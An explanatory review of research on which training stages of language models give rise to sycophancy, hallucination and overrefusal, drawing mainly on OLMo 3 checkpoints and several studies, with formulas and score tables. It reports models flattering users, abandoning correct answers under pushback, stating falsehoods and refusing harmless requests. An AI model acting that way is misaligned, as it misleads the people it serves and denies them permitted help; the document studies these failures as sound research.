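# Where sycophancy, hallucination and overrefusal come from in language model training

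## What are the training stages, the three failures and the ways to connect them?

Large language models are programs that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train them on ordinary text in a long stage that produces a base model, which can continue any document but has no fixed role. Several shorter stages then turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. These assistants have three familiar failures: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination (stating plausible falsehoods as fact) and overrefusal (turning down harmless requests).

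Researchers and developers often blame a particular training stage for each failure. The stage they blame determines whether a developer should change the web text, the example answers, the judgements of which answer is better, or the rewards. To check such a claim, researchers need the training data and a checkpoint from every stage. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most companies release only the finished model, if they release anything, but in November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2025) released OLMo 3 with what it calls the complete "model flow", from data to deployment.

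### From web text to assistant

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Pretraining runs over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages make up 76% of them, academic PDFs 14% and program code 7%, with mathematics filling most of the rest; Wikipedia and Wikibooks come to 0.04%. At each position the network gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights θ to make the token that really came next more probable:

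$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The formula has no term for truth or helpfulness, so learning to predict a common falsehood lowers the loss just as learning a common truth does.

Mid-training keeps the same objective and changes the data. OLMo 3 is trained on another 100 billion tokens, about a fifth of them synthetic mathematics and another fifth code. Question-and-answer material makes up 14%, worked reasoning 8% and instructions with responses 6%. A short stage then extends training to long documents, with two thirds of its tokens drawn again from the mid-training mix. The result is the base model.

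In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate chosen example responses to prompts. The loss is still next-token prediction, now applied to the response. At this stage OLMo 3 splits into lineages, each a series of checkpoints from one base model to one released model. The Think lineage writes out its reasoning before it answers. It trains on about 2.3 million examples, most with responses from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The Instruct lineage answers directly and trains on about 2.2 million examples. Roughly 5% of its prompts come from three safety collections. Instruct SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, because Ettinger and colleagues found that this gave better scores.

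Preference training uses judgements of which of two responses is better. The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate reward model on people's comparisons and then trains the assistant to score well on it. OLMo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works on the pairs themselves:

$$g(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{|y|}, \qquad \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big)$$

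Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response, y_r the rejected one and |y| the length of a response in tokens. The quantity g(y) is the gain in a response's log-probability since the start of the stage, averaged over its tokens. π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from the start of the stage, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the copy. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model. In most OLMo 3 pairs, a model with 32 billion weights wrote the chosen response and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected one. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged the responses. No person compared them, although the stage is still called preference training. The model can also learn any systematic difference between chosen and rejected responses, intended or not. For instance,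 chosen responses tended to be longer, and for chat data Ettinger and colleagues dropped pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes eight responses to a prompt, and a checker scores each one. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. For mathematics, the reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Code has to pass tests, and instruction-following prompts have constraints that a program can check. The name RLVR is a little misleading because general chat makes up about a fifth of the Think prompts and 29% of the Instruct prompts, and another language model grades those responses between 0 and 1. Neither prompt mix has a safety category.

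### The three failures and their scores

Sycophancy takes several forms, which need separate tests. Deference is moving towards a claim or opinion that the user states in the prompt. For example, a model asked about taxes gives a conservative answer to a self-described conservative and a liberal answer to a self-described liberal. Capitulation is dropping an earlier answer because the user objects, as when a model correctly says that 17 times 6 is 102, the user replies that it must be 112, and the model apologises and agrees. Social sycophancy is protecting the user's self-image. For example, someone who reads a partner's private messages asks how to make the partner less secretive, and the model offers tips without questioning the premise.

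Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used an existing benchmark for each form:

- For deference, the prompt gives a short biography with the user's beliefs and asks the model to pick one of two positions. The score is the share of picks that match the user, so picking at random would already score about 50%.
- For capitulation, SycEval starts from questions in mathematics and medicine and follows the model's answer with rebuttals in four strengths, from plain disagreement up to a citation. The score that matters is the regressive rate, which counts moves from a correct answer to a wrong one.
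- For social sycophancy, ELEPHANT uses requests for advice and posts from a Reddit forum where the community had ruled against the poster. A language-model judge marks whether a reply validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. The same judge also scores replies written by people, which gives a baseline, since people validate each other too.

A hallucination is a plausible false statement given as fact, such as a precise but wrong birth date for an obscure chemist. Researchers usually ask short factual questions with one checkable answer and sort the replies into correct, wrong and abstained, where abstaining means saying "I don't know". Ettinger and colleagues found that the 7B Instruct model answered 3.3% of a set of such questions correctly from memory and 79.2% with search tools, but one cannot tell from the 3.3% accuracy figure how many of the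 other replies were confident falsehoods and how many were abstentions. The error rate also depends on which questions one counts. Suppose one model gets 90 questions out of 100 right and 10 wrong, while another gets 40 right and 30 wrong and abstains on 30. The first model looks better if one counts errors among all questions (10% against 30%) but worse if one counts them among the questions it failed to answer correctly (100% against 50%). Calibration is a separate measure that compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

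Overrefusal is refusing a harmless request, typically because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen process on a Linux machine because the request contains the word "kill". Researchers usually measure overrefusal as the percentage of harmless prompts a model refuses, using prompts that share words or topics with dangerous ones. They also need to test the model on harmful prompts, because a model that never refuses anything has a perfect overrefusal score.

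### What "originates in a stage" can mean

Suppose an assistant agrees with mistaken users after SFT. At least four different histories could lie behind that.

The behaviour may have been *already present* before SFT, in which case the earlier checkpoint agrees just as often when given a prompt it can handle. SFT may have *introduced* it, in which case no reasonable prompt produces it in the earlier checkpoint. SFT may have *amplified* it from occasional to regular. Or SFT may have *brought it out*. A base model was trained on many obliging conversations but also on quarrels, and nothing determines which it continues. SFT trains it to act as an assistant, so its replies now follow the obliging pattern.

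Comparing scores before and after SFT doesn't show whether SFT introduced a behaviour or brought out an existing tendency, because the score jumps in both cases. One way to tell is to prompt the base model with a few sample exchanges that cast it as an assistant. If the behaviour appears, the tendency was there before SFT. This matters for fixing the behaviour, because removing bad examples from the SFT data should help if those examples taught it, but may do little if any set of assistant examples would bring it out.

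### Three kinds of evidence

A checkpoint comparison runs the same test on the model saved after each stage. It takes few resources and shows when a score changes, but not why, since a new stage brings a new method and new data at once. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives an example from outside the three failures, measuring how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. The Think and Instruct lineages go through the same three methods, yet after SFT Think had lost 62% of the base model's diversity and Instruct 38%. DPO then removed another 4 points in Think and 23 in Instruct, so its measured effect depends on the lineage tested. Part of the gap arises because Think had little diversity left to lose by then, so a flat score at a late stage does not prove that the stage is harmless by itself. The results also depend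 on which earlier model is used for comparison. Instruct SFT had lower diversity than the base model but higher diversity than Think SFT, the model it was trained from.

Base models are also hard to compare with SFT models because they often fail to answer in the tested format. A base model may respond to a question by writing three more questions. Yang and colleagues filtered out such replies on SycEval, and on ELEPHANT they gave base models a plain question-and-answer prompt instead of the chat template. Both steps are sensible, but they mean that the base score covers only the remaining replies on SycEval and comes from a different prompt on ELEPHANT, so some of the gap between the base and SFT scores may be due to format. Format can have a large effect on scores. When Ettinger and colleagues included a chat template's special markers in trial mid-training data, the score on a school mathematics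 test fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the model printed the markers in its answers and the scoring program could no longer read those answers.

A base model may have been trained on more than raw web text. The mid-training data of OLMo 3 includes about 1.5 million documents from the SFT set of Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 assistant, with the chat markers stripped out. Chatbot conversations also influenced the pretraining data, because Ettinger and colleagues chose web pages with the help of a quality classifier whose positive examples included collections of such conversations. A failure in the base model may therefore come from assistant-style text. Comparing the checkpoints from before and after mid-training, which are both public for OLMo 3, helps narrow down the source.

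An ablation retrains the model with one ingredient removed or changed, so it gives the most direct evidence of cause. Ettinger and colleagues ran several, but scored them all on capabilities, not on the three failures. In one, they used the chosen responses from their DPO pairs for more SFT instead. The average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO with the same chosen responses raised it to 72.9. The difference must therefore come from the DPO method and its rejected responses. In another ablation, they left out DPO before RLVR and the final score was 71.9 instead of 74.1, though they ran each version only once.

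Ablations are limited mainly by the compute they require. Training the 32B Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which is too much to repeat for every question about the data. The team used models with 30 million weights to help choose its pretraining mix, but what holds at that size may not hold for a model a thousand times larger. An ablation can also miss a cause when two datasets teach the same habit, because removing only one of them changes little.

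Data attribution estimates which training examples are responsible for a behaviour. Some methods estimate how the model's output would change if an example were missing. Yang and colleagues instead used a direction, a line in the model's internal activation space along which a trait can be read or adjusted. They found it by contrasting activations on sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to 450 prompts, checked that pushing the model along it made the model more or less sycophantic, and then measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. Such a score can rank millions of examples, too many to test one by one. It cannot show that deleting the top-ranked examples would remove the behaviour, and Yang and colleagues call a high score suggestive, not proof of cause. A story that mocks a flatterer might also score high. Confirming the cause again requires an ablation, in which the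 model is retrained without the suspect data. Attribution also requires access to the training data, which is incomplete for Tülu 3 because it starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining text is not public.

### The beliefs in question

Evidence of these kinds bears on six beliefs that are common among people who build and study assistants:

- Sycophancy comes from RLHF, because people prefer answers that agree with them. Yang and colleagues describe this as the usual explanation in earlier research, and one that researchers have rarely tested against earlier stages.
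- Hallucination is only missing knowledge, so a model that knew more would stop doing it.
- Fine-tuning on new facts causes hallucination, by teaching the model to assert things it has no grounds for.
- Too much safety data causes overrefusal.
- Developers can find the bad training examples and filter them out.
- A patch at the final stage is enough, whatever happened earlier.

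## Do models defer to users before any assistant training?

If sycophancy came only from RLHF, base models would not be sycophantic. Researchers have tested base models since 2022, and their results have conflicted from the start.

### Opposite results from one kind of test

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, published in 2022 by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models defer to users on politics, philosophy and language research. Each prompt gave a short biography of the user, then asked the model to choose between two positions. Large base models, which had had no assistant training, tended to pick the user's position.

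Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, repeated the test on Google's PaLM models. Going from 8 to 62 billion weights raised agreement with the user by 19.8%, and going on to 540 billion added another 10.0%. Fine-tuning on instructions raised it further, by 26.0% for the smallest model. The user's stated opinion caused the effect, since the models no longer favoured the matching answers when the researchers deleted it from the prompts. Wei and colleagues had no firm explanation for the effect of size, but suggested that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's view.

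In the same year, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the language-research questions on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). Only later OpenAI models with instruction tuning clearly agreed with the user.

Both results are possible because a base model's training text contains disagreements as well as agreeable conversations, and the speaker labels in these prompts, "Human" and "Assistant", do not determine which kind comes next. Wei and colleagues warned that they had tried only this prompt format and that others might give different results. None of the three companies had published its training data, so outsiders could not look for the cause there.

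### Gap, push and flip

Researchers usually measure sycophancy by counting how often a suggestion changes the model's answer. That count depends on both how far the suggestion moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately on 13 checkpoints from five open lineages with 7 or 8 billion weights. For OLMo 2, they tested the base model and the checkpoints after SFT, DPO and the final stage. For Tülu 3, which is trained from the Llama 3.1 base model, they tested the checkpoints after the same three stages. For Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, they compared the base model with the released assistant.

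The multiple-choice questions came from four datasets: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and a set from earlier research on sycophancy. The researchers gave each model each question on its own and then with a sentence in front that named an option. They wrote 40 such sentences, varying the speaker, the speaker's reliability and the force of the claim. Examples are "I think the answer is B", the same claim from a professor in the field, and the same claim from a stranger who is almost always wrong. They then measured the probability the model gave each option letter directly after the word "Answer:".

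Let *a* be the model's answer to the plain question and *x* the option that the sentence names. With p₀ for the probabilities without the sentence and p_s for those with it, the definitions are:

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(a) - \log p_0(x), \qquad \text{gap}_s = \log p_s(a) - \log p_s(x)$$

$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}_s$$

The first gap is the starting lead of the model's own answer, which Yao and colleagues use to measure firmness. The push is how much the sentence reduces that lead. One unit is a factor of about 2.7 in the odds between the two options. A flip occurs when *x* becomes the model's top answer, which requires a push at least as large as the starting lead. The relevant cases for sycophancy are those in which the model was right on its own and the sentence named a wrong option.

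Suppose one model's own answer leads the suggested one by 1 in natural log-odds, making it 2.7 times as probable. The suggestion lowers that lead by 1.5, to −0.5, and the answer flips. Another model starts with a lead of 6, or odds of about 400 to 1. The suggestion lowers its lead by 3, to 3 (about 20 to 1), so the answer stays the same. Counting flips would make the second model look more robust, although the suggestion moved it twice as far.

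Something similar happens in real lineages, where post-training (everything after the base model) multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20, depending on the lineage and dataset. Accuracy changed much less. Llama 3.1, for example, went from 64% to 67% on MMLU. Within a single checkpoint, a given suggestion shifted answers with large leads about as much as answers with small leads, to within a factor of two or three. Because their leads were larger, released models flipped less often than their base models in this single-turn test, even though the suggestions shifted them at least as much. Larger leads also make a model less likely to abandon a wrong answer when the user is right.

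### Which claims move a base model

Averaging the push over many questions ranks the 40 sentences from most to least influential for each model. Yao and colleagues chose ten contrasts from this ranking, such as a professor against an unreliable stranger, or "I insist" against "I think the answer might be". They checked whether the same side of each contrast was more influential in both the base model and its released descendant. It was in 196 of 200 comparisons across five lineages and four datasets. Some of the orderings are odd. For instance, a user who insisted had more influence than a professor, and a professor who "said" something had more influence than one who "insisted" on it.

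The 196 are not independent tests, so they are weaker evidence than 196 independent tests would be. The researchers picked the contrasts, two of the five lineages start from the same base model, and the same models appear again for each dataset. The comparison also ignores how large the differences are. In the base models, the strongest and weakest sentences were only one or two units apart. That range was several times wider in the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, while the models built on Llama 3.1 stayed within about the same range as their base.

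As a further control, one sentence merely mentioned an option, saying that B was among those listed. In the models tested, this produced between half and all of the shift toward B that the professor's statement produced. Much of the apparent deference therefore comes from the letter appearing in the prompt, even when nobody claims it is the answer. In base models, the professor's statement or "I think the answer is B" added about one unit to the effect of a bare mention. A claim by the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as a mention, and had less only after post-training. So the base models gave extra weight to an expert or a first-person opinion but did not discount a source that the prompt described as unreliable.

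It is also a stretch to say that these models defer to a *user*, because the plain format has no conversation, and "I think the answer is B" is just the first line of a document. When Yao and colleagues labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant" for the OLMo 2 base model, it still favoured expert claims, but it now preferred the professor's claims to the user's, reversing the order from the plain format.

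Next-token prediction could easily produce this kind of deference. Text that states an answer often goes on to use it, so a model lowers its loss by making a stated answer more probable. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) make a related argument that when finished assistants defer to a false belief, this is one case of a general and mostly useful tendency to revise answers in light of the prompt. They tested four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on questions the models had answered correctly. A false claim changed the answer much more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, although the user had somewhat more influence than a neutral third party.

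Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference to how much the user's false belief influenced their answers. If the models were agreeing to win the user's approval, one would expect them to agree less when the user couldn't see the answer. The result is consistent with sycophancy originating in pretraining, where there is no user to please. But it doesn't establish that origin, because training on human approval could also teach a model to agree regardless of who sees the answer.

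Wei and colleagues found that deference grew with model size. But when Yao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, "I think the answer is B" shifted the models toward that answer by 1.4 to 2.8 units at every size, with no increase for the larger models. This difference remains hard to explain, though the growth may be specific to questions of opinion, or to PaLM.

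The OpenAI result is harder to explain. Yao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed partly because flip counts reflect both push and firmness, and partly because some studies tested deference and others capitulation. Neither point explains this result, since nostalgebraist used the same single-turn opinion questions as Perez and colleagues. If a model has no preference of its own on such a question, a push of one unit would raise its probability of siding with the user from 50% to 73%. A base model that shows almost no tendency to agree with the user must therefore have received almost no push. The most likely reasons are differences in the pretraining text or in small details of the prompt, but nobody has isolated the cause.

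### Objections after the model has answered

Yao and colleagues also tested capitulation. The model first answered the plain question, and the user then replied. All models ran in the chat format for this test. The researchers excluded the OLMo 2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, which left the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral base models.

One reply was a bare objection, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," with no argument or alternative answer. To compare models fairly, the researchers sorted each model's correct answers into five groups by firmness. The base models abandoned almost none of their firmest answers and at most 20% in any other group, except for the two least firm groups of Qwen2.5. The released models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers, and Llama 3.1 Instruct abandoned nearly all of them. Even in the firmest group,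 post-trained models abandoned between 6% and 52% of answers.

Models already capitulated to users after SFT, before any preference training. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint capitulated more often than any later one, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at each stage, through SFT, DPO and the final step.

The other reply named a wrong option, using the sentence from the single-turn test, "I think the answer is X". It flipped 61% to 100% of post-trained models' correct answers when it came as a reply, compared with 12% to 52% when it came before the question. Being firm did little to stop an answer from flipping. Every OLMo 2 checkpoint after the base model dropped all of its firmest answers, and Llama 3.1 Instruct and Mistral Instruct dropped nearly all of theirs. Tülu 3 dropped between a third and three quarters, depending on the stage. Yao and colleagues call this compliance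 rather than updating on evidence, because a model that weighed the user's claim as evidence should be less likely to drop a confident answer than a doubtful one. Qwen2.5 Instruct did behave that way, dropping nearly all of its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

Yao and colleagues conclude that deference comes from pretraining and capitulation from post-training. The second claim is less secure because it rests on three base models, and mainly on user replies that object without naming another answer. When the reply did name one, the Llama 3.1 base model changed about half of its answers, however firmly the reply was worded. The base models also abandoned more answers after a bare objection on the dataset with only two options per question. In other work that Yao and colleagues cite, base models with 3 to 4 billion weights abandoned their answers about half the time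 after a bare objection. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints, writing the model's first answer for it, and found capitulation before post-training in most lineages.

Base models can therefore give in to users under some conditions, but in the lineages that Yao and colleagues tested, an objection alone sways assistants much more than base models. Yao and colleagues used a multiple-choice format, which cannot detect social sycophancy, one of the three forms that Yang and colleagues compared across training stages.

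### Base models that hardly ever flip

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) compared base and instruct versions of five models and concluded that base models barely defer. It appeared three months before *Locating Sycophancy*. Four of the five model families (Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5) also appear in the study by Yao and colleagues, and the fifth is Google's Gemma 2.

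Gupta and colleagues paired each multiple-choice question with a version containing a misleading cue. They used seven kinds of cue, including a user suggesting an answer, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong labels, and a fake earlier turn in which the assistant had already chosen the wrong option. They counted a flip when the model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the targeted wrong answer with it. Across all seven cues, the Llama base model flipped on 11 pairs and the instruct model on 5,953, so the base model had 0.2% as many flips. The same ratio was 1.2% for Gemma, 1.7% for Mistral and 3.9% for OLMo 2. Only Qwen2.5 flipped more often as a base model, with 1.5 times as many flips as its instruct model.

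The difference between push and flip cannot explain these conflicting results, because Yao and colleagues also counted flips. In their single-turn test, the base models flipped more often than the released ones.

The ratios exaggerate the difference because they compare numbers of flips rather than rates, and the base models had far fewer pairs on which they could flip. Gupta and colleagues publish the counts for each cue, so we can calculate rates for the user's suggested answer, the cue closest to deference. The table gives flips as a share of all pairs that the model either flipped on or resisted.

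| Model family | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 412 (0.5%) | 896 of 2,648 (34%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12 of 660 (2%) | 425 of 2,998 (14%) |
| Mistral 7B | 19 of 225 (8%) | 811 of 2,217 (37%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46 of 638 (7%) | 918 of 2,117 (43%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 457 of 1,801 (25%) | 378 of 2,858 (13%) |

Mistral Instruct had 43 times as many flips as its base model, but its flip rate was only about four times as high. For Llama, the gap is very large by both measures. The instruct models' rates, from 13% to 43%, are close to the 12% to 52% that Yao and colleagues found for post-trained models, so the two teams disagree mainly about base models.

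The prompt probably accounts for much of the rest. Yao and colleagues ended every prompt with "Answer:", which made a letter the natural next token, and compared only the letters offered as options. Gupta and colleagues gave the base models the same prompts as the instruct models. These prompts ended by asking for a single letter, and the researchers then compared the probabilities of 16 letters, A to P. A base model may well continue such a request with something other than an answer. The 16 letters also include "A" and "I", which are words that can begin a sentence.

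This format seems to have hidden much of what the base models could do, judging by the number of usable pairs. The Llama base model was nearly as accurate on MMLU as the instruct version when tested with Yao and colleagues' prompts. With Gupta and colleagues' prompts, it had 159 usable MMLU pairs for the suggested-answer cue, compared with 971 for the instruct version. Gupta and colleagues note that most of the base models rarely produced a readable answer letter when the prompt contained a misleading argument.

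A poor method of reading out a model's answer can also make the model look resistant to suggestion. A model that ranks the letter A first whatever the prompt would get about a quarter of four-option questions right by luck, and it would score as perfectly resistant because no cue would ever change its answer. Nobody has shown that the Llama base model behaved like this, but 2 flips in 412 pairs is what one would expect from a model that nearly did. The chat template alone probably doesn't explain the result, because Yao and colleagues also ran their base models inside it, with "Answer:" already filled in, and the suggestions still shifted the models' answers.

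Qwen2.5's base model had by far the most usable pairs of the five, and it deferred about twice as often as its instruct version. This may be because it was the only base model that could take the test properly. Gupta and colleagues suggest that it may also have picked up the habit from assistant text, because Qwen's developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. They could not test this explanation, and both explanations may be true.

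OLMo 2 allows a finer comparison because its intermediate checkpoints are public. Across the cues, Gupta and colleagues found that the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT, the largest change between any two stages. Some of that increase must reflect a real change in behaviour, but SFT also teaches a model to give a letter when asked for one, and this design cannot separate the two effects.

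The same team looked for traces of the cues inside the base models. They gave each base model the prompts on which its instruct version had flipped or resisted, and checked whether a direction in the base model's activations could separate the two groups. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Because some questions are harder than others, which could itself separate the groups, they repeated the test with the cue removed. For suggested answers, the average score excluding Qwen2.5 was 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without it. For five other kinds of cue, the averages were 0.54 and 0.52, so the test found almost no trace of them.

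Gupta and colleagues suggest that pretraining lets a model register an explicit suggestion, and that later training amplifies and reorganises the suggestion's influence on the answer. Similarly, Yao and colleagues found a ranking in base models that was also present, with wider gaps, in most released models. The two studies support the view that base models move towards a claim in the prompt, as long as the prompt elicits a real answer. They do not establish how often this changes the answer, because that depends heavily on the format.

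### A sycophancy direction early in pretraining

Both studies start from finished base models. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. They looked for directions in the model's activations that correspond to sycophancy, evil, impoliteness and humor, rather than testing whether the model agreed with users.

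A base model cannot reliably follow an instruction to act sycophantically, so the researchers had it continue short texts about a man called Alex. In one version, Alex is desperate to please and drops any opinion that someone disagrees with. In the other, he prides himself on intellectual honesty. Each text then puts him in a situation, such as being asked whether a friend's business idea is as brilliant as the friend believes. Another language model scored the continuations, and the researchers kept only those that were coherent and showed the intended character. They averaged the model's activations for each version and took the difference between the two averages as the sycophancy direction. To test this direction, they added a multiple of it to the model's activations while the model wrote about new situations, and checked whether the text became more sycophantic.

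This worked from 0.22% of the way through pretraining, after roughly 13 billion tokens. At earlier checkpoints the model could not write coherently enough for the method to apply, so the direction may have formed even earlier. Directions from these early checkpoints also made the final OLMo 3 Instruct model more sycophantic, though those from later checkpoints generally had more effect. The direction changed during pretraining. Across the four traits, the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, where 1 means an identical direction and 0 an unrelated one. The effect of steering on sycophancy dropped at the DPO stage. Most of the findings held for Apertus, a second open model, from its earliest public checkpoint at 1.4% of pretraining.

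Mid-training on instructions cannot have created this direction, because it was there long before mid-training began. Ordinary pretraining text must have been enough to create it, although that text may include some chatbot conversations.

A sycophancy direction shows that a model can produce sycophantic text, but it does not show how often the model does so when a user states an opinion. Pretraining text is full of flatterers, and a model has to represent what they would say to predict that text well. It also has to represent villains. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found an evil direction by the same method, and adding it to the OLMo 3 base model raised its evil score by about 13 points from a baseline of 1.6, on a scale of 100. The model could write an evil character when steered this way but almost never did so by default.

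It is also unclear whether researchers are all studying the same direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues derived theirs from stories about Alex and his friends, whereas Gupta and colleagues derived theirs from the choice of a letter after a misleading cue. The method matters even for a single trait. Directions for the trait "evil" derived from character descriptions, dialogues and stories all worked, but their similarities to one another were below 0.5. In four of the five model families Gupta and colleagues tested, the base model's direction had an average similarity of only 0.04 to 0.10 with the instruct model's.

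Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training draws out traits the model already acquired during pretraining. They have good evidence that this is true of the representation of a sycophantic character. But adding an early direction to a finished assistant shows only that the assistant still responds to it, and its everyday agreement with users might depend on something else. A more direct test would be to subtract that direction and see whether the assistant agrees less often with mistaken users.

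## Which post-training stage adds the most sycophancy?

The stage that adds the most sycophancy varies by model. SFT adds most of the social kind, such as validating a user who is in the wrong. The stage that most increases deference or capitulation differs between training recipes, and some stages reduce one form while making another worse.

### Scores from base to final model

Yang and colleagues ran their three benchmarks on the released checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights from Hugging Face. SmolLM3's preference stage uses anchored preference optimisation, a relative of DPO. Its developers then merged the result with a checkpoint for long documents to make the final model, whereas OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 end with RLVR. Scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

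| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals (SycEval) | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| User's opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Self-image (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
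| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After SFT, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is largely in place by the end of SFT and that preference training plays a secondary role.

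The 92% figure somewhat understates the effect of preference training, because the scores don't start from zero. On the opinion questions, Tülu 3 went from 84.8% to 92.0% during DPO. If we count only agreement above the 50% expected from random picks, its SFT checkpoint had 83% of the amount measured after DPO. The count of four also depends on which measures are averaged. The ELEPHANT score in the table combines four of the seven measures that Yang and colleagues report for open-ended replies. With all seven, Tülu 3's score rises slightly during DPO, from 79.1 to 80.6, and the count becomes five.

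Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3, whose score rose during DPO on every benchmark. SmolLM3's score did not rise on any benchmark during preference training.

### Where each form rises

Social sycophancy rises most clearly between the base model and the SFT checkpoint. On Reddit posts where the community had ruled against the poster, the OLMo 3 base model emotionally validated the poster in 20% of its coherent replies, and the SFT checkpoint did so in 74%. The rate rose from 18% to 56% in Tülu 3 and from 14% to 61% in SmolLM3. People replying to such posts validated the poster 7% of the time. When given a statement that contained a doubtful assumption, the base models already accepted the assumption in 77% to 86% of coherent replies, compared with 78% to 89% for the SFT checkpoints.

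The base scores are uncertain, since only 15% to 48% of the base models' replies were coherent enough to count. In another test, the models only had to give a verdict on the poster. The OLMo 3 base model cleared the poster in 99.7% of cases and the SmolLM3 base model in 0.2%, because each gave nearly the same label whatever the post said. Still, the jump in validation is probably too large and consistent for poor formatting to explain.

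DPO then changed the style of OLMo 3's social sycophancy more than its average score suggests. On the same Reddit posts, the share of replies that validated the poster rose from 74% to 88%, and the share that avoided direct guidance rose from 66% to 84%. But the share that accepted the poster's framing fell from 88% to 71%.

SFT made models less likely to give in to rebuttals only on the mathematics questions, although the base models have the highest rebuttal scores in the table. On those questions, SFT cut the rate at which models abandoned correct answers from 77% to 47% in OLMo 3, from 66% to 37% in SmolLM3 and from 55% to 28% in Tülu 3. On medical questions, SFT raised the rate from 66% to 86% in SmolLM3 and from 61% to 80% in Tülu 3, while OLMo 3 stayed at about 85%. This may be because a better-trained model can check a mathematical claim by redoing the calculation, but has no similar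 way to check a medical claim.

A model that never changed its answers would abandon no correct ones, but it would also reject every valid correction, so both rates matter. During DPO, Tülu 3 abandoned fewer correct answers (51% to 45%) and accepted more valid corrections of its wrong ones (70% to 79%). OLMo 3 abandoned more correct answers (61% to 64%) and accepted fewer valid corrections (76% to 71%). DPO therefore made Tülu 3 better at telling good objections from bad ones and OLMo 3, if anything, slightly worse.

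Deference to the user's opinions rose most at a different stage in each model. In Tülu 3, SFT added 12.7 points and DPO another 7.2, mostly on philosophy questions. In OLMo 3, SFT added 8.0 points, DPO 2.2 and RLVR 11.7. The RLVR increase is surprising because that stage is supposed to reward correct answers, but a language model graded the replies to general chat prompts and may have favoured those that agreed with the user. Yang and colleagues did not retrain the model without those prompts, so this explanation is a guess.

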